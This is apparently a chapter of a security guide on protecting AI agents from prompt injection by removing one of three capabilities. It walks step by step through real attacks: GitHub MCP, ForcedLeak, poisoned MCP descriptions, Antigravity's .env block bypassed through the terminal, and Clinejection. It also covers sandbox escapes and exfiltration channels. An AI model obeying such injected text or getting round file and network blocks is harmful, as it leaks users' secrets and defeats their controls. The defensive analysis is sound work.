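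Inspecting tools one at a time would catch little, as Zhao and colleagues' survey of public servers shows. They checked 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for the ability to take in outside text, read private data or send text over the network. They ran the tools as well as reading their descriptions, and confirmed at least one of these capabilities in 1,062 tools. Of those tools, 1,043 had exactly one capability, 17 had two and only 2 had all three. The survey probably missed some risky tools, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain. It also did not count tools that can only change or delete things, which Meta's rule would classify as C.

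Zhao and colleagues then combined popular tools into ten chains, each with all three capabilities, and planted instructions in text that the first tool would read. They ran each chain ten times in the programming tool Cursor, set to act without asking for confirmation. Nine chains leaked private data at least once. The chain that leaked most often, in eight of its ten runs, combined a web reader, a file reader and Gmail. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a project-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. The researchers suspect the model did not treat these tools as naturally connected.

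The result also depended on the model. In a further test of the web, file and Gmail chain, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer can therefore use an inventory to identify which attacks are possible, but not to estimate how often they would succeed.

### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

A tool's marks depend on everything it does, which may be more than its name suggests. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used software that relies on a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools. The paper's example is a weather tool that also saves the requested city, updates the user's profile and reports the request to an analytics service. The tool needs a C, even though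 its description mentions only the weather.

In most of the mismatches, the description promised functions that the code lacked, so the share of tools with hidden outward effects is well below 10%. But some of the hidden effects are deliberate. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers flooded OpenClaw's marketplace with add-ons that looked useful but stole passwords or other data. According to *ASTELD*, a first audit found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, and later reports put the total at 1,184.

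A tool's name may be accurate but too broad to show what the tool can do. Zhao and colleagues found all three capabilities in two tools, one of which is called "execute-command". It can run ordinary commands to download a web page, print a file of passwords and upload that file to another computer.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. The server's developer writes these labels and could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the standard tells applications not to rely on labels from servers they do not trust. Even an accurate label can mislead. A tool that fetches web pages can fairly be called read-only because it changes nothing on the user's side, but its requests may carry private data. For developers who need certainty that a tool cannot send data out, the MCP project recommends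 network controls or a sandbox.

The descriptions also belong in the inventory, because the model reads them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a malicious server with no access to files or mail can use its description to make the model call other servers' tools.

### The GitHub case

A single connector can also supply all three capabilities. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows this with the official MCP server for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps each project in a *repository*, which may be public or private. Anyone can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Anyone can also read its *pull requests*, which propose changes to the code.

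The researchers set up a user with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They then filed an issue on the game, which a person would have taken for a clumsy compliment. In the text, quoted by Willison in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known and asked the reader to look at the README files (introductory pages) of all the author's repositories.

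The user asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, then fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the game's public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

A developer can find the danger in advance by asking the three questions. Strangers can write issues, so the connector is marked A. It is also marked B, because the server works through the user's account and can read whatever the user can, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The C is easier to miss, because the agent wrote only to the user's own repository and sent nothing to an address belonging to the attacker. A developer who asked where the data went might have seen no problem. Asking who could see it would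 have revealed the problem, because the repository was public.

The user was allowed to make every call in the attack. The researchers exploited no bug in the server's code, so GitHub could not solve the problem by correcting the server. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Its proposed remedy is a software-enforced rule allowing only one repository per session. An agent working on the public game could still read strangers' issues and write publicly, but it would lose B because it could not reach the private repositories. Invariant Labs sells software for such rules, but the logic is simple enough to check by hand. The rule prevents jobs that involve several repositories. It also covers only GitHub, so an agent with a mail connector in the same session would still have private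 data to leak.

### Having a tool and being authorised to use it

An inventory records what an agent can do, but it does not establish whether the agent should make a particular call for a particular request. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of common software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let developers choose which tools or actions an agent has, but none checks by default whether the specific values in a call are authorised before running it.

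In his demonstration, an agent has a tool that changes which bank account receives a merchant's income. He scripted a model output that called this tool with an attacker's account number, and LangChain ran the call. The software checks that the tool exists and may check the input's format, but an attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the program treats the model's output as proof of the user's permission.

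Mellafe Zuvic's remedy checks each call against a list of approved accounts and a maximum amount, which the operator sets and the model cannot change. In his tests it stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and another 29 from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. Because he tested his own product with mock payments, these results are only encouraging. His audit is more useful to other developers because they can check it against the public code, though it describes default settings, and a careful developer can add the missing check.

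A list of approved values does not specify who may choose among them. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and open an issue in a named repository. The agent may put text from the PDFs into the issue, but that text should never determine which repository the issue goes to. Hidden instructions in the PDFs could change the destination, or the agent could mistake a table heading for the repository's name.

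Zheng and colleagues therefore specify which source may fill each part of a call. For example, the user chooses the destination, while the PDFs supply the table values. When they replayed recorded test cases with all sources treated as equally trusted, their checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 actions it should have refused. They call this evaluation preliminary and have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

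For the mail assistant, this means noting next to each C which details of a call decide where the data goes, and who may supply those details. For the send-mail tool, the key detail is the recipient. A rule that only the user may name the recipient would have stopped the theft of the reset link. But if she tells the assistant to "reply to the supplier", the address has to come from the supplier's message, so the rule must let her authorise "the sender of this message" without typing the address.

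## Keeping untrusted content out

If an agent has all three capabilities, its developer can begin by removing A, the processing of untrusted content. The agent can still access private data and take actions, which Meta calls a BC configuration, but it reads only text from people the developer trusts. If a malicious instruction never enters the context, the model doesn't need to distinguish it from a harmless one. It is hard to know who wrote each piece of text, though, because the record of its author can be lost as text moves between people and systems.

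### Filtering by author

For a personal mail agent, the filter can be a list of approved senders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* also describes a more ambitious filter for an agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. The agent's developers want it to work at scale with few interruptions, so they filter every source of data by "author-lineage" rather than have a person approve every change. People review and release material that the filter has blocked by mistake.

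Meta does not define author-lineage further. The word "lineage" suggests that the filter should trace a text back to whoever first wrote it, rather than stopping at the last person who saved or sent it. For example, if an employee copies an error message from a public forum into a company document, the employee is the document's author, but a stranger wrote that part.

The filter has to run in ordinary software, before the text reaches the model. If the model has to read a message to decide whether to trust it, the message is already in its context. The filter also has to cover everything a tool returns, including subject lines, file names and error messages.

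### What the mail assistant can no longer do

Four of the mail assistant's five tools return text that outsiders can write. To remove A, the developer has to restrict all four.

| Source of text | Restriction | What the office worker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox search | lists only messages from approved senders | any sign that someone new has written |
| Message reader | opens only those messages | summaries of new enquiries, newsletters and most automated mail |
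| Calendar | shows only events that she or an approved colleague created | help with invitations from outsiders |
| Web pages | opens only sites where she trusts everyone who can write | most searches for suppliers' opening hours |

Restricting only the mail tools would still let untrusted content in by other routes. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists documents and calendar invitations, along with emails, as sources of malicious instructions.

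With the filter in place, the mail assistant in the earlier attack reads the colleague's note about the meeting but not the delivery enquiry or the newsletter. The stranger can't get the reset link, but the summary covers only one of the three messages. If the enquiry had come from a real customer, the assistant would have skipped the message that most needed an answer. The developer can partly make up for this by having ordinary software add the number of messages the filter held back to the summary, which is safe because a number can't carry an instruction.

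The filter also needs a reliable way to recognise senders. The sender supplies the name and address at the top of an email, so a stranger can put the manager's address there. Mail systems can check whether a message really came from the domain in its address, and the filter should accept only messages that pass this check. The office worker should also keep the list of senders herself, in a place the assistant cannot edit. Otherwise an injection that got through once could add its author to the list.

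### How often web pages carry injected instructions

The filter blocks a great deal of harmless text, so it helps to know how common hostile text is. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. This left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

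They also worked out who had put each injection there.

| Who wrote the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| someone supplying content, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| a user, for example in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators wrote four-fifths of the injections, but on 106 of the 285 hosts the text came from someone else (last column). If a developer approved whole websites, the agent would still read an injected comment or job advertisement on one of them. The developer would need to filter by author within each site, and most sites give an agent no dependable way to do that.

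Few of the injections were attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then labelled the whole collection by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels. Of these injections, 8,469 were meant to make the model produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. About 4,100 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. Only 13 were requests for secrets or the hidden system prompt. Another 157 contained commands, some of which would delete files or database tables.

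The researchers took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received plain text, because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. In six runs the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The experiment measured only how often injected text changed a summary. The models had no tools, and an agent might follow injections more or less often.

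People viewing the pages in a browser would have missed about 87% of the injections, which were in parts of the page that browsers do not display or in text that the site had made tiny, pale or covered up. In Meta's review step, a reviewer deciding whether to release a blocked page therefore has to read the raw text that the model would receive.

Google also searched Common Crawl, in an April 2026 study. It used software to find phrases typical of injections and its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the surrounding page, and people then checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data. Some were instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. When the team repeated the search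 on several editions of the archive, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many.

Both studies probably undercount injections, because they started from known phrases and the archive omits most social media and pages behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents, in which case the archive's software would record a clean page. The larger problem for the mail assistant is that the archive contains no email. The figure of one in 124,000 is for an average web page, but someone who wants the office worker's reset link will email her. The figure is mildly reassuring for an agent that browses widely, but is almost no help in estimating the risk to an agent with a public email address.

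Injections can also come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft identified more than 50 prompts aimed at AI assistants, from 31 companies in 14 industries, and warned that such prompts can bias an assistant's recommendations on subjects such as health and finance. An approved supplier that would never steal a password might still add a sentence to its product page asking AI assistants to recommend it. The office worker can trust that supplier to deliver goods without trusting it to instruct her assistant.

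### A stranger's text in the company's own database

Outsiders can often write to a company's internal systems, so text from those systems may not be safer than text from the web, even if it looks safer. In the debate over Meta's rule, a participant asked whether a company could trust its own customer database. The *ForcedLeak* attack, which the security company Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, strongly suggests that it could not.

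The target was Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce for building agents that work with customer records. Salesforce also offers a feature called Web-to-Lead, which lets a business put a form on its website for possible customers, known as leads. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions conference attendees as typical users of such forms. Each entry goes into the same database as the rest of the company's customer records. The attack had five steps, according to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*:

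1. The attacker fills in the form and puts instructions in the Description field, which Noma chose because it accepts long text.
2. An employee asks the agent to deal with the new lead, as part of ordinary work.
3. The agent retrieves the entry and follows the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's.
4. It looks up private information about leads in the database.
5. It adds an image to its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. Loading the image sends the data to the attacker's server.

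The injected text, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, was a fairly simple list of four requests. The requests were for the colour that red and yellow make, the number of leads, the leads' email addresses, and a "preview image" whose address included the answer.

Salesforce's content security policy, which allowed images only from a fixed list of domains, should have stopped the image. But one domain on the list had expired, and The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that it was on sale for as little as $5. Noma's researchers registered it and received the leads' data on their own server. Noma sells security for AI agents, so it had a reason to present the flaw as serious, but Salesforce confirmed the flaw and changed its product.

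The Description field still held text written by a stranger after Salesforce had stored it, so the tool that read it should have been marked A, for untrusted input, as well as B, for private data. A developer taking inventory could easily have missed the A, because the tool reads the company's own customer database, whose contents seem trustworthy. A filter by author would have to label each field separately to catch this, because an employee may have written the notes on a lead while an anonymous visitor wrote the description.

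A filter that blocked all untrusted text would have been little use to the sales staff, who want an agent that reads what strangers write in the form. Salesforce instead restricted where the agent could send data. It recovered the expired domain and, on 8 September 2025, began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. According to The Hacker News, the company described this as a control for "after a successful prompt injection", so it accepts that hostile text will sometimes get in.

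Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers hijacked Agentforce through another public lead form, and that the agent could return customer data by email. Similarly, text in a form in Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to share documents, could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send customer data to an attacker's email address. Salesforce and Microsoft have fixed these flaws.

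A list of trusted senders is also vulnerable to expired domains. If one of the office worker's former suppliers lets its domain lapse, whoever buys it can send mail from an address on her list. The message will pass the check on the sender's domain because the buyer controls that domain.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A filter on emails, web pages and database records can miss the tool descriptions that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers supply, which the model reads before the user asks for anything. A *poisoned* description contains instructions for the model that are unrelated to what the tool does.

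Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the attack on an agent with two MCP servers. One is a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. The tool's description is a single harmless sentence when the user installs and approves it. The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description, and the application doesn't tell the user.

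In the new description, the attacker claims that WhatsApp messages must now go through a "proxy" number, which is the attacker's own, and must include the user's recent chats as proof of identity. When the user next sends a message, the model changes the recipient and attaches the recent chats. Invariant Labs got the programming tool Cursor to do this. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed only "Hi" unless the user scrolled to the right.

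The attack works even if the model never calls the fact tool. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not help, because that server only supplies a description, and the stolen data leaves through the genuine WhatsApp server.

Attackers can also write a poisoned description that takes effect only after a trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could choose a trigger that matches sensitive material, such as the format of an access key, to collect only the valuable conversations. In another example, from Willison, a tool for adding two numbers has an extra text input called "sidenote". The tool's description instructs the model to copy the contents of a private file into that input, and the tool then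 sends them to the attacker before returning the sum.

Invariant Labs later repeated its WhatsApp attack without a malicious server. A stranger sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after listing recent chats. The researchers found this slightly harder, and had to begin the message with characters that imitated the end of a record in the tool's output, a technique similar to SQL injection. They suspect that models give tool descriptions more weight than text that tools return. They published no success rates, so this is only an impression. If it is right, a developer who screens messages but accepts every tool description is still exposed to the more effective attack.

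The remedy is to treat whoever runs the server as an author. The developer accepts descriptions only from approved makers, and the application keeps a copy of the text the user approved and refuses to load any other version. These checks would have blocked the fact tool's changed description, but not the stranger's WhatsApp message, which came through a server the user had good reason to trust.

### Trusted people, untrusted text

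Even a correct list of authors has limits, because it identifies accounts, not the people using them. A thief who obtains a colleague's password can write to the office worker from the colleague's real address. If the colleague also has a mail assistant, the thief may not need the password, because he could hijack the assistant instead. The email worm that Greshake and colleagues described would spread this way, with each hijacked assistant sending the injection from an account that the next victim trusts.

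Honest colleagues also pass on hostile text. Suppose the manager forwards the delivery enquiry with the note "Can you deal with this?" The message comes from an approved sender but contains the stranger's hidden paragraph. Software can remove the quoted part of a forwarded email, but then the assistant cannot help with the enquiry. Attachments raise the same problem, and so does text pasted into a new message with no record of who wrote it.

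Meta's coding agent would probably face a harder version of this problem. Programmers use software packages from outside the company, and the agent may read those packages' documentation and error messages. Employees may also submit code that another AI agent wrote after reading public web pages, and the company's records would name the employee as the author.

Any of these failures is serious in a BC configuration, because the agent can still read the whole inbox and write to anyone. The filter makes $p_A$, the probability that a malicious message reaches the context, small but not zero, and it does not lower $p_B$ or $p_C$. Removing A therefore works much better for an agent whose material comes from a small, stable group of authors, such as a team's own reports, than for one that handles correspondence.

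Filtering the context does not remove untrusted text from the model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and nobody has fully checked them. If someone has planted text there that teaches a model to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase, a trusted colleague could use that phrase by accident. The agent would then act against its user even though every word in the context came from an approved author.

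## Taking away private data and sensitive systems

An agent that has to read strangers' text can still be fairly safe if it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Removing that access (B) leaves what Meta calls an AC configuration. The agent may read any web page, fill in forms and write files. Its developer accepts that an injection will sometimes take control of it, and tries to ensure that the attacker gains nothing when that happens.

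### An isolated machine and an empty browser

A sandbox for an agent is usually a separate computer, often one simulated in software, that holds only the files the task needs. If an injected instruction makes the agent delete everything, only the files in the sandbox are lost, and the developer can start a new sandbox. The sandbox may still contain passwords, which programs often keep in *environment variables*, settings that commands on the machine can read. An agent in a sandbox on the office network may also be able to open internal pages that don't require a password.

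An agent's browser can also give it access to private accounts. When someone logs in to a site, the site stores a small piece of data called a *cookie* in her browser, which the browser sends back with later requests to keep her logged in. An agent working in the office worker's everyday browser can therefore act as her on every site where she is logged in, without knowing her passwords. Meta's design for a web research assistant, in *Agents Rule of Two*, avoids this with a restrictive sandbox whose browser starts with no such data.

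OpenAI offers a similar option in ChatGPT Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. In "logged out mode", the agent can act on websites but can't use the user's accounts. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended this mode for any task that doesn't require an account. He thought logged-in mode was best for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and was already letting coding agents open a browser that had none of his logins. But he considers deciding when it is safe to log in an unfair burden to put on almost any user.

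### Credentials that can do little

Many agents can't work without some access, but developers can restrict what an agent's credentials permit, how long they last and how much they can be used to spend. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves a program's right to use a service. Suppose a research agent uses a paid search service with the company's main key. An attacker who steals the key can run up charges until someone notices, and can read the company's stored files if the key opens those too. If the key instead works only for searches, expires after an hour and has a £10 spending limit, the attacker can get at most £10 worth of searches.

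Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, also recommends credentials that expire quickly. He would combine them with cryptographic proof of identity so that investigators can trace each action.

It can be hard to tell how much a credential permits. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, examined the agents that Google ran on the public repository of its Agent Development Kit. One agent's token allowed it to write to issues and pull requests. That permission covered editing other people's comments as well as posting new ones, so someone who stole the token could have made a maintainer appear to approve a malicious change. Google paid no reward for the finding, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, but it tightened the repository's security.

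### The mail assistant and the research agent

Removing B defeats the purpose of the mail assistant. The developer has to remove the three tools marked B, which search the inbox, read messages and read the calendar. The assistant also can't send mail from the office worker's account, because a message in her name could commit her to a purchase or deceive a colleague. Only the web tool is left, and she can't use it to check whether she is free on Thursday. A test version with invented mail, like Meta's Email-Bot without B, is useful to developers but not to the office worker.

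She could paste a single message into the assistant and ask for a draft reply. But the message may itself be private, and it could contain hidden instructions for the assistant to send the rest out through the web tool.

Research on the open web is a much better fit. Suppose she asks an agent to compare the prices and delivery times of five packaging suppliers. The information is public, and the agent needs to open unfamiliar pages and fill in enquiry forms. An injected instruction to read her email would fail because the browser isn't logged in to her account. The agent also can't open pages behind a login, such as the price list her company has negotiated with its current supplier, so she has to look those up herself.

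Her request may still contain private information. Meta limits the research assistant's access to such information "beyond the initial prompt" and tells the user how the agent might share her data. If she mentions that her company plans to drop its supplier, a malicious page could get the agent to pass that on. She should include only what she would be willing to tell a stranger.

### The dispute over "safe"

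Willison objected to Meta's diagram marking every pair as "safe" because of the combination of A and C. In *New prompt injection papers*, he saw no neat way to correct the rule, because making an exception for one pair would complicate a simple rule about any two. Meta instead changed the label to "lower risk". ArcHound, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *New prompt injection papers*, had suggested stronger wording, with "safe" changed to "danger" and "danger" to "OMG stop".

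Mick Ayzenberg of Meta defended the rule by pointing out that B covers every sensitive system, not only private data. He gave two examples of agents without B, one in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production.

With this reply, the rule does cover the most obvious counterexamples. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* describes a hypothetical insurer's agent that reads claim documents and can approve payments. A claimant's document contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim and pay €4,800 into his account, and the agent follows it. No private data leaks, so Willison's trifecta does not cover the attack. Under Meta's definition, the payment system counts as a sensitive system. The agent therefore has A, B and C, and may not work unsupervised under the rule.

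The rule only works if B (access to private data or sensitive systems) is defined broadly, but the broad definition makes the rule hard to apply. To establish that B is gone, a developer has to rule out every route to a sensitive system, including routes through other programs that later use what the agent has written.

Ayzenberg also spoke only of outcomes for the agent's user. A hijacked research agent with no access to the user's accounts could still send spam or fill strangers' enquiry forms with rubbish. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats its rule is not sufficient to prevent, so "lower risk" applies more to the user than to these strangers.

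### A blocked file in Google Antigravity

Antigravity is Google's code editor built around agents that use its Gemini models. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on it, described in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. The user in the demonstration kept passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`. As programmers commonly do, he had listed it in `.gitignore`, which tells the version-control program Git to leave certain files out of the shared code. By default, Antigravity blocked its agent from reading files on that list.

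The researchers hid an injection in one-point type in an online guide to connecting an Oracle business product. The user gave the agent the guide's address and asked for help with the connection. According to Willison's *25th November 2025* (2025), the injected text advertised a code visualisation tool that supposedly needed a short summary and a few snippets of the user's code.

The agent tried to open `.env` with its file reader, but the software blocked it. It then got the keys by running `cat`, a command that prints a file's contents, in the terminal. It put the keys and some of the code into a web address and had a browser agent open it. The address was on a site that logs visits for whoever set up the page, and that site was on Antigravity's default list of permitted sites. This route worked only if the user had switched on the browser tools, but PromptArmor says it found three others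 that did not require them.

Google had blocked one tool from reading the file, but the agent could still read it through the terminal. An operating system can block both if the developer runs the agent under a separate account that doesn't have permission to read the file. It is safer still to keep real keys off the machine and give the agent test keys with a low spending limit, because then little is lost even if the block fails completely.

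Neither measure would have removed B entirely. Meta's diagram lists source code as sensitive, and the agent needed the user's private code to do its job. It would still have had all three capabilities without the keys. It was not properly supervised either, because under the recommended settings it decides for itself when to ask the user before running a command.

PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and gives no success rate for the attack, so its demonstration shows only that the attack was possible. PromptArmor published without first reporting the flaw privately because Google already warned new users that Antigravity might leak data. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* reports a similar attack in which the agent used the terminal to read a planted key from an environment variable. Protecting the `.env` file would not have stopped it, because the key was available elsewhere on the machine.

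### From an issue title to a release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an agent that used Claude to read and answer new issues on the project's GitHub page. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called *workflows*, on temporary machines. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

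Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). He copied the repository and wrote an issue title instructing the agent to install a supposedly necessary package. The agent did so in every attempt, and the installation ran code Khan had chosen.

The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline, as Willison (2026) notes in *6th March 2026*. Those belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version of Cline every night. Khan found that the only secret directly exposed to the agent was a key for Cline's Anthropic account. Rizwan (2026) adds in Cline's own report, *Post-mortem*, that the agent could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code.

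| | Issue-triage workflow | Nightly release workflow |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | a new issue from anyone | a timer, at about 2 a.m. UTC |
| Secrets it held | a key for Claude | credentials for publishing Cline |
| Use of the shared cache | could add files to it | installed packages from it |

The triage and nightly workflows shared a *cache*, where workflows store downloaded packages to save time. A workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries once the total exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker who controlled the triage machine could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

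Anyone who stole these nightly credentials could also publish an update for ordinary users. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher, not to one product. The third, npm, ties it to a package, and Cline used the same package for its nightly and regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several messages, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page Cline checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software and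 Cline found no malicious code, but someone with the token could have published malware instead.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue that an unknown person opened on 28 January, before Khan had published anything. This person had apparently copied the injection from Khan's tests in a public repository. Khan also saw suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the token, so the route through the agent and the cache is likely but unproven.

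A developer who applied Meta's rule to the triage agent could easily have got the wrong answer. Its tools clearly gave it A and C, but the only visible sign of B was the Anthropic key, and the developer might have thought a spending limit on the key was enough. The access that mattered came from running commands on a machine that shared a cache with the release workflow. Rizwan writes that the set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This suggests that a better test for an AC agent is to ask what a hostile stranger could reach by typing commands on its machine.

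Cline has since stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and has stopped using long-lived npm tokens. If the token had expired at the end of the nightly run, it would have been useless by 17 February. But an attacker whose code was running inside the release workflow could still have published during the run.

An agent can also reach sensitive systems through another agent. On the Google repository that Lisichkin examined, a public-facing agent posted its comments from an account with collaborator rights. A comment from such an account could start a more powerful agent that Google had reserved for trusted people. In a simulation of this set-up, Lisichkin got the public agent to post such a comment and start the other one. Here too, someone who checked only the public agent's own tools would have missed the danger.

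### The claim that two properties are enough

At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, Fogel said that research had already shown attacks working "with only two of the properties present". Infosecurity Magazine's report of the talk does not name the research. If the claim applies to Meta's three properties, it is a serious objection to the rule.

The claim may apply only to Willison's list. In the talk, Fogel described Meta's rule as a limit of two "trifecta properties", and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* calls it a budget for Willison's three. The insurer's agent shows that the claim is true of Willison's list, but Meta's definitions already cover that case.

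One possible source is Fogel's own research. In July 2026 he and two colleagues at the company Pillar Security published a series on sandbox escapes in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that the agent usually wrote something inside the sandbox that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so it seldom had to break the sandbox itself. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the two findings about its tools.

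The series came out after the talk, but the work behind it took several months, so the connection is only a guess. An agent that can get a program outside its sandbox to run its code has access to a sensitive system, so the series doesn't refute Meta's rule as Ayzenberg defines it. But the escapes do undermine a developer's confidence that she has removed B, because an agent allowed to write files can sometimes use that ability to get B back. Fogel still considers the rule a helpful way to limit damage, but he also wants live monitoring that can detect and stop a hijacked agent as fast as it acts.

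## Blocking outward actions

If an agent needs both text from strangers and private data, its developer can still remove C, the ability to change things or send information outside. In this configuration, which Meta calls AB, an injected instruction may make the agent find a password, but the agent cannot send it to the attacker.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls this "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. The office worker wants her mail assistant to read her whole inbox and have access to her calendar, but she can press the send button herself. Outward actions are also simpler to check than the other two capabilities. Software can decide whether to block a message by checking its destination, which is always available to the program that sends it. Filtering out untrusted text requires identifying its author, who is often not recorded.

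The hard part is finding every channel through which data can leave. Willison himself calls the ways a tool could pass data to an attacker "almost limitless". In several publicly reported leaks, the vendor had closed the obvious channels, but the data left through one that looked harmless.

### The mail assistant without outward actions

Two of the mail assistant's five tools, the one that sends mail and the one that fetches web pages, have a C. The developer can replace the mail-sending tool with one that saves a draft for the office worker to read and send herself. The web tool can read stored copies of pages instead of contacting the sites. The three tools that read her inbox and calendar stay as they are, so the assistant can still summarise the delivery enquiry, find a free slot and write a reply.

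The stranger's attack still works until step 6. The assistant finds the newest reset message and reads the link, but it can only save a draft addressed to the outside address. The draft stays in her account unless she sends it, and an unexpected message to a stranger is fairly easy to notice. A subtler injection could get the assistant to copy the link into its draft reply to the delivery enquiry, far below the signature, where she might miss it.

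The office worker mainly loses speed, because the assistant can no longer confirm a visit while she is in a meeting. *Agents Rule of Two* allows a compromise, in which the agent sends mail to trusted recipients on its own and a person checks the rest. This keeps her data from the attacker, but not from trusted recipients who shouldn't see all of it. For example, an injected instruction could get the assistant to send the letter about her salary to a colleague she trusts only with meeting times.

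C also covers actions that change data without sending anything, such as deleting messages. Controls on outgoing traffic do not prevent these actions, so the developer has to leave out the tools that perform them or make their effects reversible, for example by moving deleted messages to a folder from which the user can restore them.

### Controls on outgoing traffic

The simplest control is an *allowlist*, a fixed list of permitted destinations. Software outside the model blocks requests to any other destination. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows an allowlist in the settings of Codex, the company's coding assistant, next to a choice of HTTP methods, which are types of web request. GET, for example, asks for a page, while POST submits data. Allowing only GET does not prevent leaks, because the address of the requested page can contain data.

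The list of permitted domains also has to exclude any that an attacker could use to collect data. ForcedLeak sent data out through an expired domain on Salesforce's list, and the attack on Antigravity used a permitted site that logs its visitors.

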